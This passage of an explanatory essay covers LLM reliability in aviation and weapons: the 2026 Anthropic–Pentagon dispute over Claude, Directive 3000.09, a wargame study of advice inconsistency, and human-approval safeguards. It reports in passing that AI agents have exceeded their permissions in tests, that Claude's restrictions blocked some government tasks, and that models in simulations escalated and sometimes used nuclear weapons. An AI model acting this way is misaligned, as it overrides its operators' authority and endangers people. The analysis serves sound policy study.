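The most plausible design is a Simplex arrangement, in which conventional level A software checks each of the language model's commands against terrain, other traffic and the aircraft's limits, and takes over if necessary. The certification evidence would then mainly concern that software. In cruise, it could hold height and heading while the crew decide what to do. Close to the ground, there may be no command that is safe to hold for even a few seconds, so the software would have to land or climb away by itself. The manufacturer would therefore have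 to build a conventional autopilot that could do the most difficult part of the job.

Small drones are a more realistic place to start. The FAA says that level D may be enough for some of them, even when a failure could cause loss of control, because nobody is on board. But success with drones would be only limited evidence for passenger aircraft. A model that flew drones for a million hours without a crash would probably have a crash rate below one per 330,000 hours under those conditions. The limit for an airliner is 3,000 times lower.

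## The dispute over Claude in autonomous weapons

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether a company that considers its model too unreliable for a weapon may forbid that use. An aircraft maker has to convince an outside regulator that its software is safe, but the US military sets most of the rules for its own weapons and judges whether they meet them.

### The limits Anthropic wanted to keep

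US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It defended the surveillance ban mainly on civil liberties grounds and the weapons ban mainly on reliability grounds.

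On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. He added that such weapons can't be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, but thought they might one day be critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he blamed the "basic unpredictability" of today's models.

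Amodei's statement gives neither a failure rate for Claude nor a rate at which Anthropic would lift the ban, so outsiders can't check his judgement or tell what evidence would change it. His judgement is plausible, given how often agents have exceeded their permissions in other tests, but none of those tests involved weapons.

The ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't enforce it technically or see the Pentagon's prompts. Deleting the clause would have let the Pentagon use Claude more freely, but it wouldn't have changed how likely Claude was to follow an order.

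### The Pentagon's reasons for refusing

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no say over lawful military operations. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic on 24 February. He called its concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Three days later, after Anthropic refused his terms, he announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from sensitive defence systems.

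Pentagon officials also feared that Claude might stop working when they needed it. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, the Pentagon had a good objection, because officials could not wait for a supplier's permission while a missile was approaching. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules.

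The court also found that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the model stays the same until the Pentagon tests and installs a new one. These findings largely address the fear of interference during an operation, but an unchanged model can still refuse an order worded one way and carry out the same order worded another way. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In 2025, for example, a commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

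Both sides were therefore worried about unreliability. Anthropic feared Claude would attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon feared it would fail to act. Regardless of the contract's terms, repeated tests on realistic orders could measure how often each failure occurs.

### Where the court cases stand

On 27 August the California court set aside one of the Pentagon's two designations, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that observers expected the government to appeal.

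On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, applying a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply-chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions" but held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. The majority also reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic's training shapes each one. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of usage restrictions.

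On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government. Neither ruling in Anthropic's dispute decides whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets.

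### Reliability, authority and principle

The dispute combines a factual question about Claude with a question about authority and a moral question about killing.

| Question | Anthropic | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Is Claude reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons? | Not yet | Wants to judge this itself |
| Who may decide? | The military makes military decisions, but a supplier may rule out some uses | The military, within the law |
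| Should a machine decide to kill if it is reliable? | Possibly, with proper oversight | Its rules allow this under certain conditions |

Who should decide is a separate question from how reliable Claude is. Anthropic knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, but nobody elected it to make military policy. The Pentagon is accountable to elected leaders and knows how it would use the weapon, but it also wants the weapon in service. In the interview reported by Fortune, Amodei also said that private companies can't keep deciding such matters and that Congress should set the limits. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reported that Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability.

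### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in January 2023. The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon:

- *Semi-autonomous weapons* attack only targets that a human operator has selected.
- *Operator-supervised autonomous weapons* select and attack targets themselves, but an operator can monitor and stop them.
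- *Autonomous weapons* can select and attack targets without further human involvement after someone activates them.

All of them must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander can assess an area, decide that using the weapon there would be lawful, and launch it to find its own targets.

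The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests. Together, these must provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. Scharre (2023), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, points out that the earlier version used the stronger word "ensure". The new wording lets the department decide how much confidence is sufficient, much as Europe's AI Act leaves open what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

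Testing under realistic conditions matters because the same weapon can be far more dangerous to civilians in one place than another. Suppose it recognises 99 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. In a desert with 100 vehicles of each kind, it would attack 99 military vehicles and one civilian one. In a town with 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would attack about 10 of each.

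A contract for "all lawful uses" would not exempt Claude from the directive. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive and only has to notify Congress within 30 days, whereas changing a contract requires the supplier's agreement. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other leading model in an autonomous weapon.

### Asking models for advice in a crisis

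Researchers have used wargames to study how consistently language models make military decisions. An early experiment, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024), gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked each to advise the American president in its own words. Earlier studies had made models choose from a list of actions, which makes answers easy to compare but hides any advice that isn't on the list.

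The researchers collected 20 replies to the same briefing and compared all 190 possible pairs. They used BERTScore, which represents each token as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context, then matches it with the most similar token in the other text. If B(i, j) is the similarity between replies i and j, the inconsistency score is

I = average of 1 − B(i, j) over all pairs

Identical replies score 0, and unrelated ones score about 1. To interpret values in between, the researchers altered ordinary texts and scored the results. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping much of the wording gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign that two replies differed in meaning.

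At temperature 1, all five models gave advice that differed in meaning from run to run. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. The models became more consistent when the researchers added an incident in which an American ship misfired and killed people on the Chinese side, perhaps because a specific event leaves fewer sensible responses.

Lowering the temperature reduced the inconsistency, but even at 0.2 the replies of the four OpenAI models still differed in meaning. The researchers then set the temperature to zero and reworded the briefing in 20 ways without changing its meaning. For most models, this caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at 0.2. Larger changes, such as replacing the crisis or the model's role, had about the same effect as a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 for most models. The paper's abstract suggests that rewording alone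 can matter more than sampling, but in the detailed results only the larger changes did, and those might reasonably call for different advice.

Two replies can also score high without contradicting each other. One pair from GPT-4 scored 0.73. The first reply advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second advised opening a hotline and speeding up the delivery of automated defences. Both recommended going to the United Nations, and a president could follow most of the advice in both. By contrast, two long plans that differed only in whether to open fire might score low, because nearly all their words would match.

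The five models are now far behind the best available, so their scores are weak evidence of how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra would perform. The Princeton study found that agents released up to May 2026 had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, though it tested them on customer service and research tasks. The Pentagon would have to repeat the wargame with the model it planned to use.

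A simulation can safely test whether a model changes its advice when the facts stay the same, but not how often that advice would be wrong in a war. This one covered a single type of crisis, had no correct answer to score against, and didn't include human advisers, who might also have disagreed with one another. It also tested advice to a president, which is a very different task from deciding whether a vehicle is a tank.

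Greater consistency wouldn't make the advice good, either. Shrivastava and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which models tended to escalate conflicts and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

### The case for letting machines decide

Automation has the clearest advantage when people can't react in time. Suppose a missile travelling at 300 metres per second appears 6 kilometres from a ship. It will arrive in 20 seconds. If the radar needs 5 seconds to confirm what it is, and the ship must fire at least 10 seconds before impact, the crew has 5 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together, that leaves half a second for each. A rule that required human approval for every shot could get the crew killed.

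However, this argument supports automation in general, not language models in particular. Ordinary software can compare an object's speed and course with fixed limits, and engineers can test it much more thoroughly than a language model, which may also be too slow. A language model would be more useful for interpreting messy information, such as intercepted messages and field reports, but decisions based on such material usually allow time for a person to check them.

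Supporters also argue that a machine could save lives without being perfect, because tired or frightened soldiers attack the wrong targets. If soldiers wrongly attacked civilians in two of every 100 engagements and a machine did so in one, insisting on human decisions would double the number of wrongful attacks.

The comparison would have to include enemies who try to deceive the machine. A disguise that fooled one drone would probably fool every other drone running the same model, so a single weakness could cause hundreds of wrongful attacks before anyone noticed, even if the model had a low average error rate in tests. Soldiers can also make the same mistake, but they differ more from one another than copies of a model do.

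### The case for a ban

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has proposed banning generative AI from weapons. *Assured autonomy* (2025) quotes her view that nobody should use it "to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon" until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact). Her proposal goes further than Anthropic's restriction because it also appears to cover a model that guides a weapon after a person has chosen the target.

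Cummings' ban would in principle be temporary, because it depends on what researchers can predict. They may never be able to predict each error. If lifting the ban required only a reliable estimate of the error rate, testers could meet that requirement for a narrow task in familiar conditions, but would struggle to meet it for a war against an enemy who keeps changing tactics.

Other objections would remain even if the weapon never misidentified a target. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the Pentagon's directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. One such problem is that a weapon can kill someone no human individually decided to kill.

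The directive's answer is that a commander decided to use the weapon and must do so within the law. This answer is more convincing when the commander can foresee what the weapon will attack. An officer who switches on a missile defence system for ten minutes over open sea can foresee almost everything it might hit, but an officer who sends a drone over a city for a day can't.

For current language models, the case for a ban on fully autonomous use is stronger than the case against it. Defence against fast attacks doesn't require language models, and there is no public evidence that they choose targets more accurately than soldiers do. This judgement could change if tests under realistic conditions, including attempts to deceive the model, showed that it made fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers. Even then, better test results wouldn't answer the moral objection.

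### A human with seconds to approve

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision may not resolve the dispute. People tend to trust automated systems too much, according to research by Cummings that Shrivastava and colleagues cite, and time pressure leaves little chance to question a recommendation.

Suppose an operator sees "enemy vehicle, 97 per cent" and has five seconds to approve an attack. Without a separate source of information, such as a live camera image, the operator has almost no basis for disagreeing. If operators approve 98 per cent of recommendations, whether the recommendations are right or wrong, they will stop only one wrong attack in 50 and block one correct attack in 50, so their approval adds no useful judgement.

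Operators may approve most recommendations because the system is usually right, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless. The military could test whether operators catch errors by planting wrong targets in exercises and comparing how often they reject wrong and correct recommendations. If the two rates are nearly the same, the approval step isn't a safeguard. The exercises should use the same screens, time limits and number of alerts as real operations, because an operator who catches errors when handling one alert may miss them when handling twenty.

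The effect of approval also depends on what happens if the operator doesn't answer. If the target is a parked vehicle, the weapon can hold its fire, and the attacker usually loses only a chance to strike. A few seconds might be enough for the operator to stop an obvious mistake, such as an attack on an ambulance. But if a missile is approaching a ship, holding fire could kill the crew. People can use more judgement before the attack, when they decide when to switch the system on, what area it covers and which kinds of object it may shoot at. Ordinary software can then enforce those limits.
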